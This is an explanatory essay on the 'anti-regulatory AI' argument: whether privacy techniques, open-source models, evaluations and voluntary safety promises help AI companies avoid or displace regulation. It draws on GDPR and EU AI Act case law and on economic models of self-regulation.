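# The "Anti-Regulatory AI" Argument: Is AI Safety Used to Weaken Regulation?

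## What the argument claims and where it came from

The "anti-regulatory AI" argument is that technologies and practices that companies present as making artificial intelligence safe can also help those companies avoid existing law and prevent new law. The name comes from *Anti-Regulatory AI*, a paper that Rui-Jie Yew of Brown University and Brian Judge of the University of California, Berkeley, presented in November 2025 at EAAMO, an academic conference on algorithms and equity. Both also belong to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on AI safety, so the criticism comes from within the field.

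The paper uses "AI safety" broadly to cover techniques for protecting privacy and reducing bias, tests of what a model can do or tends to do (evaluations), and work on making a model behave as people intend (alignment). Other writers use the term only for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. The paper's criticism extends beyond that narrower project, since half of its examples concern how data is handled.

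The laws at issue are recent and still changing. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), it already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028. The Act was amended in 2026, and *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments mainly gave the EU more time. In the United States, both Congress and the states can make rules for AI, and the division of power between them is in dispute. *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 intended to limit state regulation. Several governments have also founded AI safety institutes. The intergovernmental Seoul Statement of Intent, as quoted in an analysis from LawAI, a legal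 research institute, limits their role to research, testing and guidance.

### Drivers, radar detectors and file-sharing

The argument's framework comes from *When Code Isn't Law* (Wu, 2003), an article about music piracy. Tim Wu, then a law professor at the University of Virginia, wanted to explain why people were disobeying copyright law on a huge scale while still obeying most other laws. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had popularized the idea that "code is law", meaning that software constrains what its users can do much as a legal rule would. Wu looked instead at how people burdened by a law can use software to reduce that burden, as they might use lobbying or tax avoidance.

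A group that dislikes a law can try to change it through lobbying or litigation, or it can avoid the law, which lowers the expected penalty without changing the law's text. Some avoidance is evasion, as when a bank robber wears a mask. Some is what the legal theorist Leo Katz called "avoision", which is conduct that stays legal by exploiting the gap between what a law is for and what it covers. One of Wu's examples is a taxpayer who cannot deduct a gift to her son, so she devises a complicated loan with the same effect.

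Wu works through the choice with a driver. Driving at 80 miles an hour where the limit is 55 is worth $50 to this driver. The fine is $500 and the chance of getting it is 20 per cent, so the expected cost is $100 and the driver keeps to the limit. Now the driver can buy, for $40, a radar detector that removes all risk of a fine. Speeding brings $50 and costs $40, and the driver speeds. In general, people invest in such a mechanism when

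expected benefit > (expected cost − the mechanism's effect on that cost) + price of the mechanism.

Repealing the speed limit would serve the driver as well as a radar detector does. If the campaign for repeal costs $100,000, no single driver will pay for it, though 100,000 drivers could pay a dollar each and gain $5 million in total. Collecting the money is difficult because repeal also benefits drivers who gave nothing, whereas a radar detector benefits only its buyer. Wu concluded that scattered groups tend to avoid laws, while organised groups tend to change them.

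File-sharing software helped music listeners avoid copyright enforcement, much as radar detectors help drivers avoid speeding tickets. Copyright owners had rarely enforced their rights against people who copied at home. They pursued the publishers, record manufacturers and other intermediaries needed to distribute copies in bulk. Napster, which appeared in 1999, stored no music itself and let users take songs directly from one another's computers. But it lost in court because it kept a central server for searches, and the courts found that it could have blocked the suppliers of infringing files. Later designers tried to avoid this weakness. Gnutella had no central server, and its network crashed in the summer of 2000. KaZaA and similar programs gave more of the work to users with fast connections, and the companies behind them had no power to shut the networks down. In April 2003 a federal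 judge found two such companies, Grokster and StreamCast, not liable, since users could have kept swapping files even if either company had shut down. Wu doubted that the ruling would survive appeal, and in 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against the companies, holding that a company that promotes its software for infringement is liable for its users' infringement.

The programs succeeded because copyright enforcement depended on intermediaries and because most people saw little wrong in copying for friends. Wu thought few other laws had comparable weaknesses. An argument that AI companies avoid a law in the same way therefore has to identify the weakness in that law.

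### Six technologies, two mechanisms

Wu classed code as an avoidance mechanism, writing that "[n]othing the code designer does rewrites laws." Yew and Judge depart from Wu by arguing that a technical practice can also be a change mechanism, a way of influencing the content of future law or whether there will be any. They apply this expanded scheme to six technologies.

| Mechanism | Technology or practice | Frame | Alleged anti-regulatory function |
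|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Encryption | Privacy, security, safety, sovereignty | Takes data outside laws on personally identifiable information; keeps the rewards of data sharing without the costs |
| Avoidance | Decentralised training (computation spread over many devices or organisations) | Privacy, collective benefit, distribution of power | Bypasses data protection law; hides the sources of data from copyright enforcement |
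| Avoidance | Synthetic data (generated by computer) | Less bias, more privacy, more varied data | Bypasses duties of consent and attribution, and rules on personal data |
| Change | Open-source models | Innovation, shared research | Secures exemptions; turns vague definitions to competitive advantage; gives control over the surrounding ecosystem |
| Change | Evaluations and benchmarks | Scientific rigour, immaturity of the science | Promotes voluntary commitments; makes industry the technical authority; legitimises self-governance |
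| Change | Alignment techniques | Automatic safety, with no human in the loop | Obscures reliance on human labour; blurs who is liable |

Evaluations are one example of how safety work could weaken regulation. A company promises certain safeguards if its tests find that a model has reached a certain capability. It describes the tests as rigorous, which makes the promise look like adequate control, but it also describes the science of testing as young, which makes it seem wise for legislators to wait and for governments to fund better tests. Those better tests then give the promise more authority. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, the practice of fighting a wildfire with a controlled one, because self-governance takes the place of binding rules that might otherwise have been adopted.

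The extension changes the claim, because a radar detector works even if the driver never mentions it, whereas an evaluation has no effect on a bill until somebody cites it to a legislator. Much of the evidence for the change mechanisms is of people doing this. Anthropic, for instance, advised California in 2024 that the "nascency" of evaluation was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively. This could be called ordinary lobbying that cites technical work. The technical practice matters in its own right only if it made the lobbying more persuasive.

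The theory also fits its new subject somewhat poorly. Wu's avoiders were music listeners who could not organise. The leading AI companies are few and rich, so under the theory one would expect them to spend money on changing the law. Yew and Judge cite a count in which the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. An organised company can also avoid laws, especially if the technique is cheap or useful for other reasons. But then those other reasons, rather than the law, might explain why the company adopted it.

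### Frames, washing and pretexts

In the paper, a frame is a description that highlights some functions of a technology and leaves out others. A frame can be true. For example, a company might introduce end-to-end encryption, which makes messages unreadable to everyone outside the conversation, and accurately describe it as a privacy measure. That description doesn't mention that the company can no longer give the text of those messages to a court or regulator, and so saves the expense of dealing with such requests.

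Yew and Judge distinguish framing from two more familiar accusations, washing and pretext. Washing means promoting a virtue in a way that exaggerates what a practice does or hides its bad effects. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this accusation in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), describing an industry of "ethics washing" in which companies paid for research to create the illusion of action and so stall real regulation. A pretext hides a motive. If the company in the example had encrypted its users' messages so that it couldn't answer subpoenas, and had cited privacy as cover, privacy would be a pretext even though the messages really were safer. Critics have to compare a claim with its effects to prove washing, and they need evidence of motive to prove a pretext. They can point out a frame without doing either, so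 framing is the easiest of the three charges to establish and the least damning.

Because of this choice, Yew and Judge do not argue that the techniques necessarily fail to protect people, or that the frames are necessarily false. They write that whether the three data techniques protect people is "orthogonal to our analysis", so a company would not refute their argument by showing that its encryption works.

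That neutrality is hard to sustain for the avoidance mechanisms, because avoision depends on a gap between a law's goal and its coverage. Suppose a privacy law covers only identifiable data, and a company alters its records so thoroughly that nobody can single out a person from them or use them against anyone. The company has left the law's scope, but it has also achieved the law's goal. It has exploited that gap only if it can still profile the same people and act on the profiles. Nobody can tell which has happened without asking how much protection the technique gives. Yew and Judge come close to granting this in their conclusion, where they keep a place for technical expertise in judging the industry's claims.

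### How strong a claim

Critics may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The weakest, about function, is that a practice can reduce or redirect legal oversight, whatever anyone intended. A careful reading of the law and an account of how the technique works are enough to support it. A stronger claim, about purpose, is that companies adopt or promote the practice in order to get this result. Evidence for it would be internal documents, or conduct that makes little sense on any other motive. The strongest claim, about outcome, is that oversight ends up weaker than it would have been without the practice. Statutes and memos can't settle this claim, because it requires a comparison with what legislators and regulators would have done otherwise.

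One of these claims can be true without the other. For example, a company that encrypts messages for its customers' sake may escape a legal burden without intending to, and a company that tries to stop a bill may fail.

The evidence in *Anti-Regulatory AI* consists of legal analysis and company statements, such as blog posts, consultation responses and published safety policies. It gives good support to claims about function, though for several techniques it shows that a company has a legal argument available, which a court might reject. Yew and Judge do not measure outcomes. Their wording is inconsistent about intent: they define their subject by what technologies do, yet four of the six functions in their table begin with "Use in attempts to", which implies intent.

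One of their examples suggests how hard measurement would be. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that open-source software should fall outside the AI Act, and the final Act exempts open-source systems, with exceptions for high-risk and some other uses. In the same response Google argued that privacy-enhancing techniques would make it difficult to meet the draft's requirements on datasets, but the final Act has no explicit exemption for those techniques. Neither outcome shows what the legislators would have written if Google had said nothing.

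### Ethical AI and the tobacco comparison

The suspicion is older than the term. Around 2018, after scandals over personal data, military contracts and facial recognition, large technology companies began to publish ethical principles for AI and release tools that check software for bias. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, argued in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019) that this language served a corporate effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Ochigame described three options for any technology: no legal regulation, with ethics left voluntary; moderate regulation, which requires technical adjustments that reduce profits only slightly; and restrictive regulation, which limits or bans use. Companies tend to accept either of the first two and oppose the third. While four cities in California and Massachusetts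 banned facial recognition in 2019, Microsoft lobbied for laws that would require tests for bias instead. Yew and Judge apply this ranking to the science of evaluations.

Ochigame's main example is the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In late 2018, its staff drafted a statement on a California bail reform that expanded the use of software to score defendants before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed any use of such scores and thought the draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix. Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, complained privately that the Partnership would "water down" such objections. By Ochigame's account, Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, later discussed how promoting AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though they said their intentions had been better.

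Private messages and meetings are better evidence of purpose than anything in the 2025 paper, but they come from one participant's account, and not all of them support the same conclusion. Ochigame acknowledges that some of the people involved had honest intentions and that some of the research was useful. None of the major firms in the Partnership sold pretrial scoring software, so they had no sales to protect. The facial recognition bans passed while the campaign for ethical AI was at its height. Ochigame also remarks that big firms may prefer mild regulation to none because they can better afford to comply, which is part of the opposite charge, that big firms use safety rules against smaller rivals.

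Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared the technology industry's funding of universities with tobacco companies' funding of research. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer reached the public, the tobacco companies took out full-page advertisements in over 400 newspapers, declaring their concern for people's health and promising to cooperate with those who protected it. They then funded research on a large scale, most of it unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and cited the spending in court as proof of responsibility. Abdalla and Abdalla conclude from this history that such funding can help an industry improve its public image, influence universities' decisions, steer the questions scientists ask, and find sympathetic academics to use.

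A study of the computer science departments at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto measured how far technology money had spread. Of 33 professors who had published on the ethics of AI and whose funding could be established, 19 (58 per cent) had received money directly from large technology companies. The share was the same among everyone working on AI in those departments (48 of 83). The figures show that the field depends heavily on industry money, but not that companies singled out its ethicists. They also cannot show what effect the money had on anyone's conclusions.

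Abdalla and Abdalla call their analogy imperfect and say they cannot prove an intention to influence academia. They argue that funding distorts research even without such an intention, because applicants learn what funders like. Scholars can speak confidently about the tobacco companies' motives because lawsuits made the companies' internal documents public. When Abdalla and Abdalla were writing, no such lawsuits had exposed the technology industry's documents.

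## Privacy techniques and the reach of existing law

Data laws usually apply only when the facts fit certain legal terms. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the "processing" of "personal data", meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Many American privacy laws refer to personally identifiable information, and US copyright protects only works with a human author. In an avoidance argument, a company encrypts its data, leaves it on users' phones or replaces it with artificial records, then argues that the legal term no longer fits and that duties such as obtaining consent no longer apply.

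Yew and Judge largely leave open whether this argument succeeds for encryption, decentralised training and synthetic data. European regulators and courts have since answered much of that question.

### Encryption and the shared customer list

End-to-end encryption of messages is the simplest case. Meta made it the default on Facebook Messenger in the name of safety, security and privacy. It spares the company from handing over users' messages, and this doesn't depend on a court accepting a legal theory. Amazon and Microsoft promote encryption to customers abroad as a form of "sovereignty" over their data, although a US law, the CLOUD Act, can require American cloud companies to surrender data stored in other countries. Such an order can reach readable data if the cloud company keeps a key, but if only the customer has one, the company can surrender only scrambled text.

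Advertising raises a harder problem because the companies want to learn something from the data they encrypt. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Google and Mastercard had made a deal to track retail sales that would let Google see whether online advertisements led to purchases in shops. According to Yew and Judge, the companies used private set intersection, a technique that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the lists.

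Suppose an advertising company knows that Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev saw an advertisement for a shop. A card company knows that Ben spent $40 there, Dev $25 and Ella $90. The companies want to know how many people saw the advertisement and then bought something, and how much those people spent in total. One common design has four steps:

1. The advertising company uses a public formula to turn each person's email address into a number, h. It raises each number to a secret power, a, in a form of arithmetic that makes the step very hard to undo, and sends the results to the card company.
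2. The card company raises those results to its own secret power, b, shuffles them and sends them back. It also sends its own customers' numbers raised to b, each with the amount spent in encrypted form.
3. The advertising company raises the card company's numbers to a. Because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ, anyone on both lists now has the same number on both. The company finds two matches, but the shuffling prevents it from seeing that they are Ben and Dev.
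4. It adds the two encrypted amounts, which this kind of encryption allows without decryption, and sends the sum to the card company. The card company decrypts it and reports the total of $65.

Although neither company has seen the other's list, the totals can still reveal what one person spent. If the companies repeat the exercise without Ben, they get one match and $25, so Ben must have spent $40. Draft guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives a similar example (*Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, 2026). A company publishes the combined pay of its six engineers, €550,000. Anyone who knows that five of them earn €480,000 together can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Companies can reduce this risk by refusing to report small overlaps or adding random noise to the totals.

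Google said the "double-blind encryption technology" in its Mastercard arrangement prevented either side from viewing the other's personally identifiable information. Some legal definitions of such information exclude encrypted records, including one that Yew and Judge quote, which covers only "unencrypted electronic information". Legislators who write such a definition presumably want companies to encrypt, so a company that does is hardly exploiting a gap in the law.

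American regulators have been stricter about weaker kinds of scrambling. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive claims about privacy, wrote in 2024 that hashing does not make data anonymous. A hash is a string of characters that a formula computes from data such as an email address. The same address always produces the same hash, so companies can use it to recognise one person across many services, even though the string looks meaningless. The secret powers in the example above prevent this kind of matching outside the protocol, so private set intersection offers more protection than exchanging hashed lists.

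### Data that is personal to one company and not to another

In EU law, the same record can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The leading case arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors as it considered whether to compensate them. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names, but had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB had breached its duty to inform them. A lower court annulled that finding. In September 2025 the EU's highest court set the annulment aside (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

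The law firm Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises the ruling. Coded data is not always personal data for the recipient, who may have no realistic way to identify the people behind the codes. But the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data. The SRB knew whose comments it was collecting, so it had to tell those people who would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

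The judgment therefore allows a recipient to fall outside the GDPR while the organisation that collected the data remains bound by it. The EDPB's draft guidelines limit this exemption for recipients. A contractor that analyses customer records on a retailer's instructions has to treat them as personal data if the retailer can identify the customers, even if the contractor can't. The Board says companies could otherwise avoid the law by outsourcing. A company also can't rely only on a contract in which the recipient promises not to identify anyone, because the parties can change or ignore it. If the recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who could identify the people in it, the data counts as personal for that transfer.

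The Board also defines identification broadly. A person can be identified without a name if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. In one of the Board's examples, several websites send an advertising company a code derived from each visitor's device, along with the pages the visitor viewed. The company uses the codes to build profiles and choose advertisements, so the codes are personal data even though the company never receives a name or an email address.

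This reasoning leads to different results for two possible versions of the Google and Mastercard deal. In either version, each company identified its own customers and would have needed a legal basis under the GDPR to use their records this way, because the Board counts anonymizing data as processing. If the companies exchanged only a count and a total for a large group, the result would probably be anonymous and they could use it freely. If the system told Google which individual users had bought something, the GDPR would still apply to that result despite the encryption.

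Yew and Judge's account does not make clear which version is correct. They write that the technique allowed Google to gather "even more granular data about its users", which suggests information about individuals, but also that the companies shared only the minimum needed to confirm whether advertisements had led to purchases. A system that reports only totals makes advertising more effective without adding anything to Ben's file. If Google used such a system, it did much of what a privacy law would require, though one may object to the system on other grounds.

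The deal is also weak evidence of purpose. Yew and Judge observe that encryption lets companies benefit from shared data while keeping their own datasets from competitors. Google and Mastercard would have had this reason to hide their lists from each other even without privacy laws.

### Training a model where the data lives

Federated learning, the best-known form of decentralised training, changes the place where computation happens. Normally a developer copies data to a central server and trains a model there. In federated learning the developer sends the current model to many phones, hospitals or other participants. Each one trains the model briefly on its own data and returns the adjusted weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. The server combines them in a weighted average:

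w(new) = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

Here w₁ to w_K are the weights that K participants return, n₁ to n_K are the numbers of examples each holds, and n is the total number of examples. Suppose a phone with 100 examples returns a value of 0.2 for one weight, and a phone with 300 examples returns 0.6. The new value is (0.25 × 0.2) + (0.75 × 0.6) = 0.5. The server sends out the averaged model again, and the process repeats until the model stops improving, without the photographs or messages ever leaving the phones.

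Companies promote federated learning with medical examples. An Amazon blog post has the heading "Federated Learning to save the day (and save lives)", and hospitals have used the technique to train models together. But Yew and Judge quote Shadmy and Ligett, who say a central incentive for using it is the chance to build models from personal data that is "problematic to collect directly" for ethical, legal or organisational reasons. The legal argument is that laws written to cover collecting and holding data do not apply to a company that does neither.

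This argument fails under the GDPR, whose main duties fall on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to process personal data. In a case about a Facebook page, the EU's highest court held that an organisation can share that role without having access to the data, and the European Data Protection Board repeats the point in its anonymisation guidelines. A developer that chooses the model, sends it to a million phones and sets what they compute makes those decisions. The argument is stronger under a statute whose duties depend on collecting data, because courts would have to decide whether receiving adjusted weights counts as collecting the messages used to adjust them.

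The weights may also contain personal data. Researchers have reconstructed training images from individual participants' updates, which is why careful systems combine many updates before anyone can inspect them. The finished model raises the same issue. In 2024, Ireland's regulator asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of such data. The EDPB answered in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it does not always do so, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters and someone may be able to extract it. Under the opinion, a regulator should accept that a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set, by attacking the model or asking it questions, is insignificant. The developer has to supply evidence, and regulators decide case by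 case.

That opinion leaves a way out of the GDPR, whatever the training method. If a company trains a model on personal data unlawfully, then anonymises the model and can demonstrate that running it involves no personal data, the Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it and that the earlier breach should not affect its later use. Regulators can still penalise the unlawful training. But a company that expects large profits from the model might accept the penalty as a cost, much as Wu's driver would pay for a radar detector if speeding were valuable enough. The main obstacle to this route is the difficulty of proving that a model is anonymous.

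### Google's argument about datasets

Federated learning also conflicts with laws that require a company to show its data to others. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's 2021 draft AI Act set quality standards for training and testing datasets (Article 10) and gave the authorities access to those datasets (Article 64). In its consultation response that year, Google urged the Commission to prioritize privacy-enhancing techniques over these requirements. It argued that a company using methods such as federated learning would have no direct contact with the data, so for certain systems it could not "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements" or "provide direct access to datasets".

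The technical premise is right. A company that uses federated learning can't give an inspector a complete dataset, because the data has never existed in one place. A law that required a complete central copy would force the company to create the collection of personal data that federated learning avoids. This would reduce the privacy of the people whose phones hold the data.

This does not justify dropping the duty. A developer that can send a training program to every phone can also send one that counts the examples from each age group or language, and report the combined results. An inspector would see less than with a full copy of the data, but enough to detect some failures, such as a medical model trained on almost no data from older patients. The developer also chose the method, and if that choice removed the duty, the companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason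 to adopt it.

The argument had little visible success as lobbying, since the final AI Act does not explicitly exempt these techniques. Yew and Judge point out, however, that the Act's requirement to publish summaries of training data allows for trade secrets. A company could still use the argument as a defence if an authority asks for data that the company says it can't produce.

Yew and Judge see a similar use against copyright owners. Developers often combine federated learning with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result barely depends on any one person's data. The combination hides what each participant contributed, so an author would struggle to find out whether their book was in the training data. In the avoidance scheme, this lowers the chance of detection without changing the infringement itself. Yew and Judge give no example of a developer doing this. Developers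 trained the models in the copyright disputes largely on collections they had gathered centrally, and researchers could examine some of those collections for pirated books.

### Artificial records and their originals

Synthetic data is computer-generated data used for analysis or training. A hospital might fit a statistical model to its patients' records and use it to generate imaginary patients with similar ages, diagnoses and test results. IBM describes the technique as a way to improve AI models, protect sensitive data and reduce bias. A US House of Representatives task force credited synthetic data with privacy benefits because it "does not include information on real individuals".

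Companies can make two legal arguments about synthetic data. One is that they generate the data rather than collecting it, so rules on collection, including consent, never apply. The other is that the imaginary patients in the data are not identifiable people. Yew and Judge quote a textbook on synthetic data, which concludes that a company would therefore need no further consent to use the data for a new purpose.

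Neither argument accounts for the real records the hospital started with. The EDPB explains in its guidelines that producing anonymous data from personal data is itself processing, so it needs a legal basis and a clear notice to the people concerned. The arguments might apply to the output, but only if it is anonymous. A generator can copy an unusual patient's record almost exactly, and the EDPB warns that someone who knows a few facts about a person may be able to infer new ones by querying the synthetic data.

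The Board proposes a comparison to separate harmless inferences from revealing ones. It starts with the original records, D, and the synthetic data made from them, A(D). Removing everything about one patient, John Smith, gives D′, and A(D′) is the synthetic data made from those remaining records. If an analyst can predict Smith's diagnosis equally well from either synthetic dataset, the prediction comes from general facts about similar people. If the prediction works only with A(D), the synthetic data has revealed something about Smith. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison, and adds noise to limit how much including one person can change the result.

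A dataset that passes this test for every patient, and resists other ways of identifying them, is outside the GDPR. A dataset that fails is still personal data whatever its makers call it, and the Board tells companies not to use words such as "anonymous" or "de-identified" for data about people who are still identifiable. In Europe, companies can therefore use synthetic data to avoid the GDPR, but only by protecting people from being identified. American laws may be easier to avoid. Yew and Judge cite two legal scholars, Gal and Lynskey, who doubt that many US privacy statutes apply to synthetic data at all, because those statutes cover particular sectors and define personally identifiable information narrowly.

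In copyright, the accusation is "laundering", a term Yew and Judge take from Ed Newton-Rex, a critic of unlicensed AI training. One model learns from artists' pictures and generates new ones. If those new pictures have no human author, nobody owns copyright in them in the United States, and another company can train on them without asking anyone's permission. Adobe has promoted its image generator, Firefly, as designed to avoid infringing copyright. Yew and Judge, citing a Bloomberg report, point out that Adobe had trained it partly on images from another generator, Midjourney, which had learned from real-world data.

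Yew and Judge describe the central legal premise as under appeal. The US Copyright Office had refused to register a picture for which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler listed a machine as the only author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The ruling strengthens the premise for pictures that a machine makes alone, though a person who contributes enough creative work to a picture may still own copyright in that contribution.

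Even so, the conclusion is only partly sound. The ruling means that no one can claim ownership of the generated picture as a new work, but older claims may still apply to it. If the picture closely reproduces an illustrator's drawing, the illustrator still owns the drawing, and a company that copies the picture may infringe that right. The ruling also does not decide whether the first company was entitled to train on the drawings. The second company does benefit, because any legal dispute about the original training is between the artists and the first company. That may be commercially valuable, especially if customers believe the second model is free of the problem.

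### The attempt to rewrite the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of the SRB ruling into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, would have added three sentences to the definition of personal data, according to Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. In substance, information would not count as personal for an organisation merely because another organisation could identify the person. Companies that receive coded or encrypted data would have had a firmer basis in the law's text for treating it as outside the GDPR.

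The member states rejected it. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* describes a February 2026 draft that already left out the new sentences. The EDPB and the EDPS had also opposed them, and Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". In October the governments announced their agreed negotiating position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the existing definition. Negotiations on the final text could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own position, which it had not done by late October.

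Keeping the definition leaves the SRB ruling in place, because the ruling interprets the same words. The remaining dispute is largely about who decides how far the ruling extends. In a working paper from the negotiations, the Council of the EU proposed that the EDPB should specify when coding the data effectively prevents outsiders from identifying people. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the same authorities have already stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would interpret any exemption narrowly.

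Privacy campaigners, on the other side of the debate, object to the agreed text. It would allow some use of sensitive data for training AI models, subject to new safeguards, and it clarifies the legal grounds for using personal data in training. The Austrian campaign group noyb calls the result "massive loopholes for AI" in *AI* (2026). Encryption and synthetic data are meant to take data outside the GDPR, whereas these provisions would permit companies to use data that everyone agrees is personal. Companies would have little need for that permission if the techniques were reliable.

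### Safeguards and exits

Defenders argue, with good reason, that these techniques reduce the amount of data that companies expose. A thief who breaks into a federated system's server does not find a million people's messages there. Hospitals that could not lawfully pool their records can still train a diagnostic model together. Regulators also recommend the techniques. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* lists privacy-enhancing technologies among the safeguards that the European Data Protection Board suggested for scientific research in 2026. The Board also says in its anonymisation guidelines that properly implemented encryption can support anonymisation, and that quickly anonymising data and deleting the originals can help a company justify having processed the data.

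The newsletter writer digidata argues in *Context Is Not a Loophole* that if regulators make lawful anonymisation too unattractive, companies will keep processing personal data under heavier and less transparent arrangements. On this view, the GDPR deliberately leaves anonymised data outside its scope to encourage companies to anonymise, and critics who treat every use of that incentive as evasion would leave people less protected.

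This is persuasive where the data really is anonymous. But recommending a technique as a safeguard does not mean that the law stops applying when a company uses it. The Board encourages companies to restrict access by technical and contractual means, but says that these measures are not enough by themselves to make data anonymous. Encryption is reversible by design, so a company has to consider who might be able to decrypt the data. That assessment can also change, as the Board expects AI agents to make it cheaper to identify people by combining scattered sources. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) describes the draft as stricter in several respects than the position many organisations had been working from. This suggests that some of them had been too quick to treat their data as outside the law.

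Some harms remain even when data is legitimately outside the GDPR. The Board gives the example of a bank that learns from anonymous loan records that people with a certain combination of attributes often fail to repay. The records can stay outside the GDPR, but when the bank applies the lesson to a new applicant, its prediction about that applicant is personal data and the GDPR applies again. The applicant was never in the records, however, and can't correct them. If the records misrepresent people like the applicant, encryption or added noise won't fix that. The dataset duties that Google objected to in 2021 address this problem because they concern whether the data is good enough to train on, even if it identifies nobody.

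## How a voluntary promise can displace a law

Encryption and synthetic data may help a company avoid a law that already exists. Before a law passes, a company may be able to reduce demand for it by voluntarily doing part of what the law would require. Yew and Judge compare this kind of self-governance to backburning, but they do not explain why people who want a law would settle for a promise. Economists studying pollution had proposed an explanation 25 years earlier.

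### What it costs to stop a campaign

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) adapts a theory about how established companies keep rivals out of a market. In the usual version, the company makes the market less attractive to newcomers, for instance by building enough capacity to threaten a price war. In the political version, the public is the newcomer, and it enters by campaigning for a law. Campaigning is costly, so people do it only if they expect to gain more than they spend. The company can deter a campaign by voluntarily giving people some protection, because a law would then add less.

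Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a law would deliver 60 units of protection. It has a 50 per cent chance of passing if the public campaigns for it and no chance otherwise, and the campaign costs the equivalent of 10 units. If the company has already promised s units, the law would add only 60 − s, and the public campaigns if

0.5 × (60 − s) > 10.

The public would campaign for the law if the company promised anything below 40, so a promise of 40 stops the campaign. Suppose also that each unit costs the company 1 if it can choose its own methods and 2 under the law. The promise then costs it 40, while making no promise has an expected cost of 60, because the company faces an even chance of paying 120. A smaller promise would save nothing, since the public would still campaign, and the company has no reason to offer more.

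The public expects 0.5 × 60 − 10 = 20 without the promise, and gets 40 with it if the company keeps its word. Both sides gain because nobody pays for a campaign and the company protects people more cheaply. Maxwell and colleagues also found conditions under which self-regulation leaves both sides better off. The public would be worse off only if the company delivered less than half of what it promised.

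That one-half equals the law's chance of passing, and the same match holds in general. If the law would deliver L units, has a chance p of passing and costs c to campaign for, the smallest promise that stops the campaign is L − c/p. The campaign is worth pL − c, which is p times that promise. The public therefore loses whenever the share of the promise that the company delivers is lower than the chance that the law would have passed. If the law was unlikely to pass, the company can break most of its promise and still leave people no worse off, but if the law had a 90 per cent chance, the company has to deliver 90 per cent of what it promised.

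People discount a promise they expect a company to break. If they think the company will deliver only half of the 40 units it promised, they value the promise at 20 and campaign for a law. Displacement therefore harms the public when people believe a promise that the company then breaks. AI companies have an uneven record of keeping their promises.

### When the assumptions fail

The size of the promise depends on the threat. If the law's chance of passing is one in six or less, the campaign is not worth running even when the company offers nothing, so the company offers nothing. Maxwell and colleagues tested this part of the model with data on toxic chemical releases, using growth in conservation group membership to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases as the threat grew. This supports the claim that companies respond to political pressure, though people who join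 conservation groups may also complain to companies directly or stop buying from them. It doesn't establish that the cuts kept any law from passing.

The company also needs a reason to prefer the promise. If protection cost 1 per unit under both the law and the promise, the company's expected cost without a promise would be 30, so it would do better to risk the law than to spend 40 on the promise. Displacing the law is attractive when voluntary measures are cheaper or when fighting a campaign is expensive.

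A more troubling assumption is that everyone chooses only once. In reality, the chance of passing a law rises after a scandal and falls as attention moves elsewhere. Suppose that a year after the company makes its promise, the chance has dropped from 50 to 20 per cent. The smallest promise that stops a campaign is now 60 − 10/0.2 = 10, so the company can cut its protection from 40 units to 10 without provoking one. A law passed in the first year, by contrast, would probably still be in force. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models companies, activists and regulators acting over time, and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay.

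Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that a whole industry often bears the cost when self-regulation fails, which tempts individual companies to leave the effort to others. The leading AI companies can negotiate a common promise more easily than most polluters because there are few of them.

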